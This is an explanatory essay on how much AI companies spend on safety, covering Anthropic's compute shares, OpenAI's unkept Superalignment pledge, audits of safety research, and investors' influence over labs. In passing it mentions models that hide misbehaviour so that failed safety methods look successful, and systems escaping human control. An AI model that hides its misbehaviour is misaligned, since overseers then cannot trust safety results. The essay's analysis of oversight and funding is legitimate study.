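A company's accounts can't resolve such disagreements. They might one day show how much it spends on safety teams, and outside experts could read the published research and argue about its relevance. But the additional share depends on what managers would have approved if they hadn't cared about safety, and the offset depends on when a competitor would have found the same method. An auditor could confirm that the imaginary company's team spent $20 million, but not that only $1 million of it should count.

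## What companies' compute, pledges and papers show

Some of what companies do is easier to check, such as how they use their computing power, whether they keep their pledges and what they publish. People disagree about whether safety work can be separated from a company's other research and whether companies do as much of it as they say, and this evidence helps with both questions.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, which estimates how the company used its R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. About 6% went to safety work. Of the compute used for AI-driven R&D, in which Claude agents carry out the research tasks, about 12% went to safety.

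### How Anthropic sorted its compute

Anthropic's safety category covers work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). If a project advanced safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted all of it as capabilities, which lowered the safety total. Anthropic lowered the total further by leaving out safeguards classifiers, the models that screen customers' conversations for misuse, such as attempts to design a biological weapon.

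Blocking such requests is clearly safety work, but the second rule is defensible because classifiers run whenever customers use Claude, so their computing is arguably part of serving customers and not of research. The choice could greatly change the result. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research and 4% for safeguards classifiers, with the remainder serving customers or sitting idle. The other research is then 4 parts in 68 of the company's R&D compute, or about 6%, which happens to match Anthropic's figure. Counting the classifiers with the other research raises the share to 8 parts in 72, or about 11%.

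The rule for classifying mixed-purpose work could matter just as much. If projects divided equally between safety and other purposes used 10% of Anthropic's R&D compute that week, counting half of that compute as safety would raise safety's share from 6% to 11%, and counting all of it would raise the share to 16%.

Soni reported that Anthropic called its figures conservative, and they are conservative compared with those alternatives. They would be generous by Dean and Larsen's rule, which counts a project as capabilities if it helps capabilities at all. Anthropic's rule would apparently count a project as safety if it was mostly about safety but also made Claude somewhat better at coding. Anthropic was able to sort its research, but another defensible rule could have produced half or twice the figure from the same logs.

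### What compute leaves out

Anthropic measured compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", the company wrote in a passage quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Chip use is logged, whereas the hours a researcher spends thinking about safety are hard to check.

The drawback of measuring by compute is that some safety research relies more on people than on computers. Anthropic acknowledged this, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Working out a theory of deceptive behaviour on a whiteboard, for example, uses almost no compute. Compute and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to figures in The Indian Express. The other 42% includes salaries. If safety teams have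 many staff per chip, safety's share of the research budget is higher than 6%.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how they distribute compute, how many researchers they have and how those researchers spend their time. It stresses that no single measure is reliable. For example, a company that reported having 6% of its compute and 15% of its researchers on safety would give a fuller picture than one that reported only one of those figures.

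One week is also a short sample, because a large training run can use an enormous amount of compute for a few months and then stop. If safety teams use 6 units of compute a week all year, while capabilities teams use 94 during a large run and 54 afterwards, safety's share rises from 6% to 10% when the run ends, even though the safety teams' own use hasn't changed. Repeated measurements would solve this problem, and Anthropic has said it will publish the figures regularly. It also plans to have outside evaluators inside the company monitor measures like these, but it classified the July week's work itself.

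### What the 12% means

The 12% is the portion of AI-driven research that went to safety, so it is a share of a smaller total than the 6%. Several press reports confused the two. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gave 12% as the portion of R&D compute that AI-driven research used. Ghaffary's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward safety monitoring. But the figures are shares of research, not of all computing, and the safety category also includes interpretability and alignment.

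Anthropic's summary figures don't include the share of R&D compute used for AI-driven research, but the two percentages imply that it was at most about half. If it were larger, 12% of it would be more than the 6% of R&D compute that all safety work used. If AI-driven research used a quarter of R&D compute, for example, it would account for 3 of safety's 6 percentage points. The other 3 would come from the remaining three-quarters of R&D compute, and safety's share of that remainder would be 4%.

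Claude agents' research leaned more towards safety than the company's research as a whole. This is probably partly because the most compute goes to training runs for new models, which count as capabilities work and are still directed by people.

Chan and colleagues worry that automation could speed up capabilities research more than safety research, partly because progress on safety is harder to measure. A model that hides its misbehaviour can make a failed safety method look successful. The 12% is mildly reassuring because it suggests that safety teams are keeping up in their use of agents, though it doesn't show that the agents' safety research is any good.

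### From a percentage to dollars

A dollar figure would be easier to compare with grants, but Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose the company's spending on safety research, according to Wang and Soni (2026), who read the draft for Reuters in September and reported on it in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. A prospectus describes a company to investors before it sells shares. In the draft, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive", described the returns on them as uncertain, and said it had to divide limited funds among computing, expensive staff and safety. About 80 of the draft's 261 main pages dealt with risks.

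The public version of Anthropic's IPO filing, which followed in October, groups the main costs under serving customers, R&D, and sales and marketing, with safety research included in R&D. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company runs its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that an amended version in November added text about AI safety along with the third-quarter results.

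Mowshowitz read the public version of the filing closely and concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That would be unsurprising in a document meant to sell shares. It also makes the filing a poor guide to how much Anthropic values safety, since the company may have had reasons to describe its safety spending as modest in the filing and substantial in its essays.

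Any figure has to be an estimate. Tom's Hardware started with the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, then subtracted $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $640 million for free use of Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. Six per cent of $5.93 billion is about $356 million.

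The press errors would have a large effect on this calculation:

| Reading of the July figures | Calculation | Result for the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety took 6% of R&D compute (correct) | 6% of $5.93 billion | $356 million |
| Safety took 12% of R&D compute (wrong) | 12% of $5.93 billion | $712 million |
| Safety took 6% to 12% of all compute (wrong) | 6% to 12% of $8.95 billion | $537 million to $1.07 billion |

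The $356 million figure is only an illustration. The sample week fell in July, after the six months that the spending covers, and Anthropic's costs changed quickly. In the third quarter it spent about $5 billion on short-term compute, which typically costs more per unit than capacity bought years ahead. The $5.93 billion is a minimum, but it also includes staff using Claude for tasks unrelated to research. Safety teams may also use cheaper or more expensive chips than the large training runs do, so 6% of the computing may not be 6% of its cost. A 4% share of the cost would be $237 million, and an 8% share would be $474 million.

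The figure also leaves out salaries and safeguards classifiers, so it is a better guide to Anthropic's safety computing than to its total safety spending. The 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, or roughly $925 million in half a year. On this rough estimate, Anthropic's safety computing comes to nearly two-fifths of that half-year amount.

McAleese estimated Anthropic's total contribution at $6.2 million to $32 million for 2023. Anthropic has grown a great deal since then, but McAleese's method also makes little allowance for compute, which explains part of the gap.

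### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Anthropic measured compute after using it, whereas OpenAI had promised compute in advance. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team would try to work out within four years how people could steer and control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to the effort.

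The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had obtained by the middle of 2023, spread over four years, and none of the compute it would obtain later. Suppose the company had obtained 100 units by then and divided the promised 20 units evenly, giving the team 5 units a year. If the company's annual use grew from 100 units to 200, 400 and 800, the team's share would fall from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth, even though OpenAI had kept its promise.

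The team did not last long enough to test this. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

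Those sources were anonymous, but their account fits that of Leike, who was in a position to know. Before it disbanded the team, OpenAI could perhaps have said that it intended to supply most of the compute later in the four years. Afterwards, nobody was left to receive the compute under the original plan. The promise had no schedule, no definition of the total and no outside auditor, so the public learned of the shortfall from people who left OpenAI or spoke to reporters.

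OpenAI did safety research even though it didn't keep its pledge. In late 2023 the Superalignment team published an experiment in which a weak model supervised the training of a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising machines smarter than themselves. The strong model did better than its supervisor, but not as well as it could have if trained on correct answers. OpenAI also had safety staff outside the team. But a 2023 tally that included 20% of OpenAI's compute would have counted a large sum that the team never got, so tallies should count compute only after a company has used it.

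Anthropic's record on commitments is also in dispute. Mowshowitz discusses an exchange in the autumn of 2026 between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin criticised Anthropic for removing its commitment to pause and for using so much compute to speed up AI research. He also objected to a second, weaker safety framework that Anthropic had written alongside its main one, because it had no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company.

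Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, including its very strict filters on biology questions, its refusal to sell to companies based in China and its delay in releasing Mythos. Mowshowitz agreed that these were large sacrifices, but thought that other considerations had forced several of them. The list is good evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety, but weaker evidence that it will keep its promises when it has no other reason to.

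### What companies publish

Published papers are one way to check a company's research without access to its computers. Delaney, Guest and Williams looked at papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They kept those relevant to safe AI development, which they defined as building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. This left 80 papers, about 10 per company per year, which they sorted into nine research approaches. Their views on companies' incentives also rest on this work.

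The companies had published few or no papers on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and these three approaches were expected to progress slowly without outside money. Academics and nonprofits had begun to explore two newer approaches that did not appear in the companies' papers.

The audit is good evidence of what the companies published but weaker evidence of what they did, because a company may have good reason to keep safety research secret. A paper on how to get past a model's defences, for example, could help an attacker. The authors recognised this problem. Counting papers also gives the same weight to a short study by two people and an experiment that used thousands of chips, so the 80 papers show which topics interested the companies but give little idea of how much they spent on each.

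Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a much larger collection of papers and a broader definition in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178, about one in eight, that dealt with safety and reliability. They then compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities.

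"Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, which take place before a model's release. Companies were paying less attention to problems that appear once people use the models, such as bias. The paper also found large gaps in research on the use of AI in medicine and finance, on misinformation, on addictive features and on copyright. It recommended giving outside researchers access to data on how people use the models, since the companies hold most of it.

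Whether this is a criticism depends on how the reader defines AI safety work. A reader mainly worried about a future system escaping human control may be glad that companies concentrate on alignment, while one worried about a hospital chatbot inventing drug doses will see the same figures as neglect. The first reader would also exclude many of the 1,178 papers from a count of safety work, so the one-in-eight figure is a poor measure of research on catastrophic risks.

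Neither audit tests whether work labelled as safety deserves the label. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to test this in *Safetywashing*, a study of the benchmarks researchers use to measure safety. For each of dozens of models, they combined results on standard tests of general ability, such as knowledge and reasoning, into a single capabilities score. They then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score.

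Scores on many of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with models' general ability. TruthfulQA, for example, asks questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. A more capable model knows more, so it tends to score higher even if its developers have done nothing to make it more honest. But resistance to attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers had little connection with general ability. Safety scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, got worse as models became more capable.

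Suppose a company's new model scores 10 points higher than its predecessor on a safety benchmark, and its greater general ability alone would predict a gain of 9. If the company advertises all 10 points as a result of its safety research, it takes credit for 9 that its capabilities teams produced. The paper proposed defining AI safety research as work towards goals that researchers can measure separately from general ability.

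This is the best evidence that people can sometimes tell safety work from capabilities work by the results. The test applies to benchmarks, though, not budgets. Some important safety goals, such as truthfulness, may improve with general ability, but research on them would still reduce harm, so excluding all such work would be as arbitrary as counting all of it.

### Classifying compute under audit

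Dean and Larsen have designed a way to check companies' claims about how they use their compute. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, recording the person responsible, the chips used and for how many hours, and, for research, the code and data. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit. AI models and staff would then classify each job as capabilities or other work.

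The company would publish the breakdown about every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had not counted as capabilities. These would be chosen at random, with projects that used more compute more likely to be picked. An outside auditor would check the breakdown. Dean and Larsen want the company to publish it where a false statement carries a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety framework that companies must publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and moving later to financial disclosures. By that standard, a figure in Anthropic's share prospectus would have been better evidence than one in a post on its website.

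They think a basic version of this scheme would fail under pressure, because companies could disguise capabilities work or do it on computers outside the scheme. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That would be enough to check whether capabilities research had fallen from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, the example they use. If the error is in percentage points of total compute, however, it would be larger than the share that Anthropic's safety work used in July.

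Westover and Sheffield would ignore activities that use little compute, since those have little effect on the pace of capabilities progress. This is a serious omission for measuring safety work, because some of the most useful safety research, such as theory, uses hardly any compute. Westover and Sheffield add that if the categories prove too hard to judge, regulators could drop the exemption for narrow safety work and count it as capabilities work.

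### A minimum share without a classification rule

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research. It predicts that most research will mix safety and capabilities, and that companies will know far more about the research than any regulator. To avoid having to decide what counts as safety research, it proposes making companies publish whatever they do with the safety share.

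A company that used the compute for ordinary capabilities research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to cheat. Outsiders would also notice an obvious violation. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging what the work was for.

Under the proposal, the minimum for safety research would start at about 5% of a company's total compute, low enough that using it all for capabilities would do little harm. Companies would publish the results of every job and all the code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would have full access to the records and would make sure that any capabilities progress became public. If the 5% minimum produced useful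 safety research without speeding up capabilities too much, it would rise to about 25%.

Besides the safety minimum, the proposal would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. To model the effect, the AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which is equal to a fifth of the safety compute. So even the proposal's supporters expect some of the side effect that critics of company safety research worry about.

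Anthropic's current 6% is a share of R&D compute, whereas the proposed minimum is a share of all compute. In the first half of 2026, at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending went to training, research and internal use. Six per cent of that is about 4% of the total, slightly below the starting minimum of 5%. Reaching 25% would take about a sixfold increase. Anthropic would also have to publish nearly all the work and double the share of compute it uses to serve customers, which was at most 34% including free use.

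The main drawback of publication is that it could make the research less relevant. To prevent leaks, a company might keep its latest training methods and production code out of its safety experiments. Its safety research would then use older or simplified systems, although access to the newest ones is the best reason for doing the research inside a company. The approved exceptions are meant to reduce this problem, but each one brings back some of the judgement that publication was supposed to replace.

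Publishing some kinds of safety work is also risky because it could help people misuse AI, which is the reason Delaney and colleagues give for expecting companies to keep some research secret. A minimum share measures only the amount of compute, so a company could meet it with large experiments that reveal nothing to competitors and teach safety researchers very little.

As an alternative, the AI Futures Project considers letting a company keep its safety research private. Outside auditors would confirm that the research was about safety and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capabilities insights in its best models. Regulators would adjust the minimum based on that gain. This would protect the research closest to a company's newest models, but auditors would again have to classify research and quantify something that safety researchers dispute.

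Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to AI safety nonprofits, which would let outside researchers choose the experiments. A quarter of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, for example, was about $2.2 billion, more than the $1.85 billion that Manifund's funders expect to give in the whole year. Few nonprofits could use that much compute soon, and those that tried would depend on the companies for one of their largest costs.

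## Grants and investments made in AI companies for the sake of safety

Some donors who worry about AI risk have put money into AI companies. They wanted influence over the company, profits they could later give away, or both. The company could usually spend the money however it liked, so calling it safety funding classifies it by the donor's aim rather than by what the money bought.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

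In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time, and the grant was for general support, so it could pay for any of OpenAI's work. As part of the arrangement Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director oversaw its safety and governance work.

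Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefits to come from its partnership with OpenAI, not from the extra money. It wanted a close relationship with an organisation outside universities and government that was trying to build transformative AI (AI that changes the world on an enormous scale), was advancing the state of the art and employed leading researchers. It thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted this description. It hoped that working closely with one of them would increase safety research there and make such research a more respectable career elsewhere. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

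Open Philanthropy also said it made the grant much larger than its others on AI because it was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. OpenAI also had other large donors, so the grant wouldn't make it dependent on a single donor.

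The explanation ended by disclosing personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure let readers take these ties into account, but it didn't remove the conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI, when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two leading organisations.

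Open Philanthropy itself said that most of OpenAI's work at the time was ordinary AI research. A tally based on the content of the work would therefore count only a small part of the $30 million. A tally that counted every safety funder's grants in full in the year they were awarded would add all $30 million to 2017, nearly three times Farquhar's forecast for the whole field that year.

### What OpenAI got in return

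OpenAI's backers had pledged about $1 billion, so the $30 million grant was roughly 3% of its expected funds. Some people thought that was a cheap price for a board seat. The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, found the low price worrying. He argued that if $30 million made little difference to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most likely the public support of a respected funder. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so anyone who later read the list of grants would take it as a strong endorsement.

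Commenters offered more innocent explanations, such as that a pledge isn't cash, so $30 million could have been a large share of what OpenAI could actually spend. Hoffman replied that the grant had then materially expanded an organisation whose mission increased AI risk. If he was right about OpenAI's mission, the grant was a mistake on either explanation, but Open Philanthropy plainly disagreed with him about the mission.

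Another commenter doubted that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement, since it already had famous founders and could hire the people it wanted. A third said that nobody they knew had come to trust OpenAI because of the grant. Hoffman worried more that people who took up the subject a year later would find every well-known safety group on the same funder's list and assume that the experts agreed.

People often answer the charge that the grant sped up AI by saying that OpenAI would have existed anyway. It certainly would have, because it was already more than a year old when the grant was made public. Someone closely involved, who later reviewed the correspondence and discussed it with Karnofsky, put the chance that OpenAI would have failed to start at effectively zero. More probably, OpenAI would have raised its next round before 2019, or its other donors would have given more. The same person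 remembered Sam Altman extending a friendly invitation to join in, without pressing to close a deal. That memory supports Hoffman's premise that OpenAI could do without the money, but not the conclusion about what it wanted instead.

The grant could still have made OpenAI more likely to succeed. One critic compared its research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. If OpenAI could otherwise afford 100 draws, 30 more would raise its chance of at least one success from 63% to 73%. If it had access to the full $1 billion in pledges, 30 more draws would make almost no difference. The person involved with the grant thought the comparison was wrong, because investors in research companies respond to a good story and to small milestones.

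The people who joined OpenAI may matter more than the $30 million grant. One defender of the grant, who thinks it may be the best Open Philanthropy has made, guessed that staff with effective altruist motives had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, but added that most of them would have worked at OpenAI without the grant. If the grant caused even a tenth of that speed-up, it brought powerful AI forward by a few weeks to a few months, far more than anyone in the discussion attributed to the money.

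### How the seat was lost

Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board until 2021 (Mathews and Goldman 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*). By then he had married Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI with her brother to found Anthropic, and he gave up the seat because of the conflict of interest. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board that year. Some people guess that Karnofsky recommended her.

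In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI staff, many of whom held valuable shares, pressed for his reinstatement. He returned within five days, and two of the directors who had voted against him, including Toner, resigned. People with a strong interest in AI safety held about half the board's seats at the start of 2023, by one observer's count, and none a year later.

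A seat on OpenAI's board was worth less than it appeared to be in 2017. The directors used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but the people who supplied the company's money and labour reversed the decision. Keeping the seat therefore probably wouldn't have changed much, although some supporters of the grant think the real mistake was losing it, rather than paying for it.

It is also hard to tell what Karnofsky achieved on OpenAI's board. The person involved with the grant said that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that it is difficult to show what any one director changed. Karnofsky has since said in an interview that faster AI progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare, but that whether OpenAI has done more harm than good is highly debatable. Anyone who counts funding by its effects would have to estimate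 an influence that the people involved can't measure.

### New shares and existing shares

Open Philanthropy received no stake in OpenAI in return for its money, and neither Moskovitz and Tuna nor their foundation owns one today. Anthropic's investors received shares, and the effect of buying shares depends on who is selling them.

When a company issues new shares, it receives the buyer's cash and can spend it on chips and staff. When an investor buys existing shares, the cash goes to the previous owner. Anthropic shares held by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX were sold in both ways. FTX paid Anthropic $500 million for new shares. FTX then collapsed, and in 2024 the people winding it up sold the shares to other investors for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers. Anthropic received nothing from that sale, according to Mathews and Goldman. Adding up the two purchases gives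 $1.384 billion, although Anthropic received only $500 million.

Anthropic's stock market listing included both kinds of sale. The company sold new shares, and employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their own shares on the first day, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* Money from the sale of employees' shares went to the employees rather than to Anthropic.

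Buying existing shares can still help a company slightly. Extra demand raises the share price, so the company gives up less ownership when it next raises money. It also reassures staff that they can sell their shares. These effects are too small to matter when one donor buys a widely traded share, so a donor who wants only the profits can get them with little effect on the company's work. Gaining influence requires offering something the company needs, which usually means buying new shares and so funding whatever the company does next.

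### Safety-minded investors in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz also invested. About a year later, FTX supplied most of a second round of $580 million but received non-voting shares.

Tallinn's reasons are the best recorded. After making a fortune from Skype, he put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, and he was an early investor in DeepMind and a board member. He told Semafor in 2023 that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). Instead of taking a seat on Anthropic's board, he argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy and had once run MIRI. Tallinn had mixed feelings about investing in Anthropic because he was glad to see a company that put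 safety first but saw that another competitor could speed up the race.

By 2023 Tallinn thought the strategy had failed. He was disappointed that none of the companies he had funded signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Anthropic said its policy is not to sign petitions. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the companies, but wasn't sure that it or anyone else should be building such systems.

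Moskovitz's motives are less well documented. In *Change agents*, a Forbes India profile of the couple, his wife, Cari Tuna, says that he invested "before it was obvious that these labs would make money". Both OpenAI and Anthropic stressed safety at the time. One critic of Anthropic says that Karnofsky, whose wife was one of the company's founders, advised Moskovitz to invest.

FTX's motives are the hardest to establish. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also funded several efforts to reduce the risk of AI wiping out humanity. But FTX was a business, and none of the $384 million it gained on its investment went to AI safety.

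### Influence, profits and faster AI

Tallinn has since described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He has defended it against critics by arguing that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have backed Anthropic from the start. Owning AI shares is also a kind of insurance, because his giving rises with his wealth and the world needs it most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares do best.

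Investors in Anthropic's first round valued it at around $1 billion, according to one person the company invited to take part, and its stock market value is now more than $1 trillion. A $10 million stake from 2021 could therefore have grown to several billion dollars, even after later share issues diluted it. For years, Tallinn couldn't easily sell his shares. He has said that this limits his giving, and that the policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives very soon. A public market for the shares should reduce the first problem.

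Anthropic had invited several people known for their concern about AI risk to invest. The one who described the invitation turned it down and suspected that Anthropic wanted the invitees' implied approval. Anthropic may also have wanted careful people to watch over it, but small investors would have had no influence, because they would have held their shares through a separate company whose manager cast all the votes. The manager wasn't known for being worried about AI.

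Other critics accept that a late investor's money changes little but say that this isn't true of early investors. Many of Anthropic's first employees joined because people in the safety community appeared to support it, and those employees built much of its value. An investor who criticises the company may also be shut out of the next funding round. Shareholders lose money if a rule that protects the public lowers the company's value, so they have a reason to doubt that the rule is needed.

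Tallinn agrees that supportive investors may have helped Anthropic recruit. He talked to two leading figures at MIRI around the time of his decision to invest, and the worry about signalling approval made him hesitate. Looking back, he doesn't think the world would clearly be better if he had refused. That is a fair point about his own share of the money, but the recruiting argument is harder to answer, because it concerns what the early investors as a group appeared to endorse, and venture capitalists couldn't have supplied that endorsement.

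As a partial remedy, one critic suggested that Tallinn publish any doubts about a company before investing in it, so that job applicants could read them along with the news of the investment. This would have little downside for the investor, though the company might withdraw its invitation to invest.

### When a grantmaker's backers own the shares

Tuna told Forbes India that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. They wanted to put any large profit back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Forbes estimated that the stake was worth $500 million in November 2025, and later that it was no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth $7.7 billion, more than seven times what Coefficient Giving plans to spend on AI this year. The stake may be worth much less, because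 0.8% is an upper limit.

The transfer prevents Moskovitz and Tuna from spending the profits on themselves, but the value of the charity's shares still rises and falls with Anthropic's. Suppose the stake is worth $3 billion and a new law cuts Anthropic's value by a third. The charity would have $1 billion less to give away. Its staff wouldn't lose money personally, but they would know that supporting the law could eliminate much of their future grantmaking, including grants for malaria and clean water.

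In September 2026 a blogger, Kevin Bass, claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to pay METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, and so give METR a reason to treat the company favourably. His post drew nearly 5 million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* described the claim without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation". Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, wrote that they hadn't gone to Coefficient. Tax filings by Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, don't show whether it holds the shares, because they group private holdings together without naming the companies.

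The chain of payment Bass described is plausible, but the conclusion is weak. METR refuses money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models for testing, and a captured evaluator would not have published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report. The more realistic danger is that a grantmaker may never fund certain projects, such as campaigns to halt the company's work. Outsiders could look for such gaps in the grant lists, but they would also need to know which proposals the grantmaker had turned down.

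Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest rules required grant investigators to list close relationships and financial interests that overlapped with their work and to update the list at least once a year. Its legal team could then require them to disclose a conflict to the people approving the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw. Staff couldn't trade in companies on a restricted list. However, Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* defines a conflict as one between an individual's private interests and their duties, so it doesn't cover an endowment that gains from the success of a company the grantmaker is supposed to worry about. The simplest remedy would be to sell the shares, which would end both the conflict and any further gains.

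### Amazon and Google

The largest investments in Anthropic come from companies that don't claim to be funding AI safety. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and committed up to $15 billion more, and Google has invested about $23 billion and committed $20 billion more, according to Hindustan Times. Some of the later money depends on conditions such as performance targets.

Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic are strategic, because both companies also profit from it in other ways. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion on Google's computing services by 2033 and $110 billion on Amazon's by 2036, whether or not it uses them. Together, these commitments are more than five times what the two companies have invested so far. Both also sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who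 bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, compared with 11% in 2023. All three also build or sell models that compete with Claude.

Critics call such arrangements circular because part of the investor's money comes back as payment for computing. If Google invests $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic pays Google $10 billion for chips, Google has in effect exchanged chips for shares. Safety research benefits only to the extent that Anthropic uses the chips for it.

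Anthropic warns its investors that these overlapping roles could create conflicts of interest. Its cloud partners can see its prices and contract terms and could favour their own models. They would also lose some of their fees if Anthropic wanted a delay for safety reasons, which would give them a reason to object. But they might welcome the delay if it gave their own models time to catch up.

### What Anthropic's voting rules prevent

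When OpenAI's board collapsed in 2023, Anthropic's customers and investors asked its chief lawyer whether the same could happen there, and he told them that it couldn't. The main reason for confidence now is a system of five classes of shares, which Anthropic's listing documents set out. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describe how the classes divide votes from ownership:

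| Share class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share, 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through a joint company | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
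| N | Strategic partners | None on general matters | Yes |

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, so their $41 billion gives them no vote on general matters, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. These shares generally become ordinary voting shares (Class A) if sold to an unrelated buyer. Even then, all the Class A shareholders together couldn't outvote the founders, who hold a single Class F share and decide by majority among themselves how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

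The rules protect the company well against a hostile takeover. Before the listing, some people worried that an activist investor could buy enough shares to abolish the trust, replace the managers with people who cared only about profit and sell the shares at a higher price. This was conceivable under the older rules, which let a large enough majority of investors end the trust, according to a paper discussed in Fortune (2026). Ending it now takes the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders, NPR reports.

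The trust can elect four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that the trust's appointees became a majority in April 2026. The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, but the directors it appoints could.

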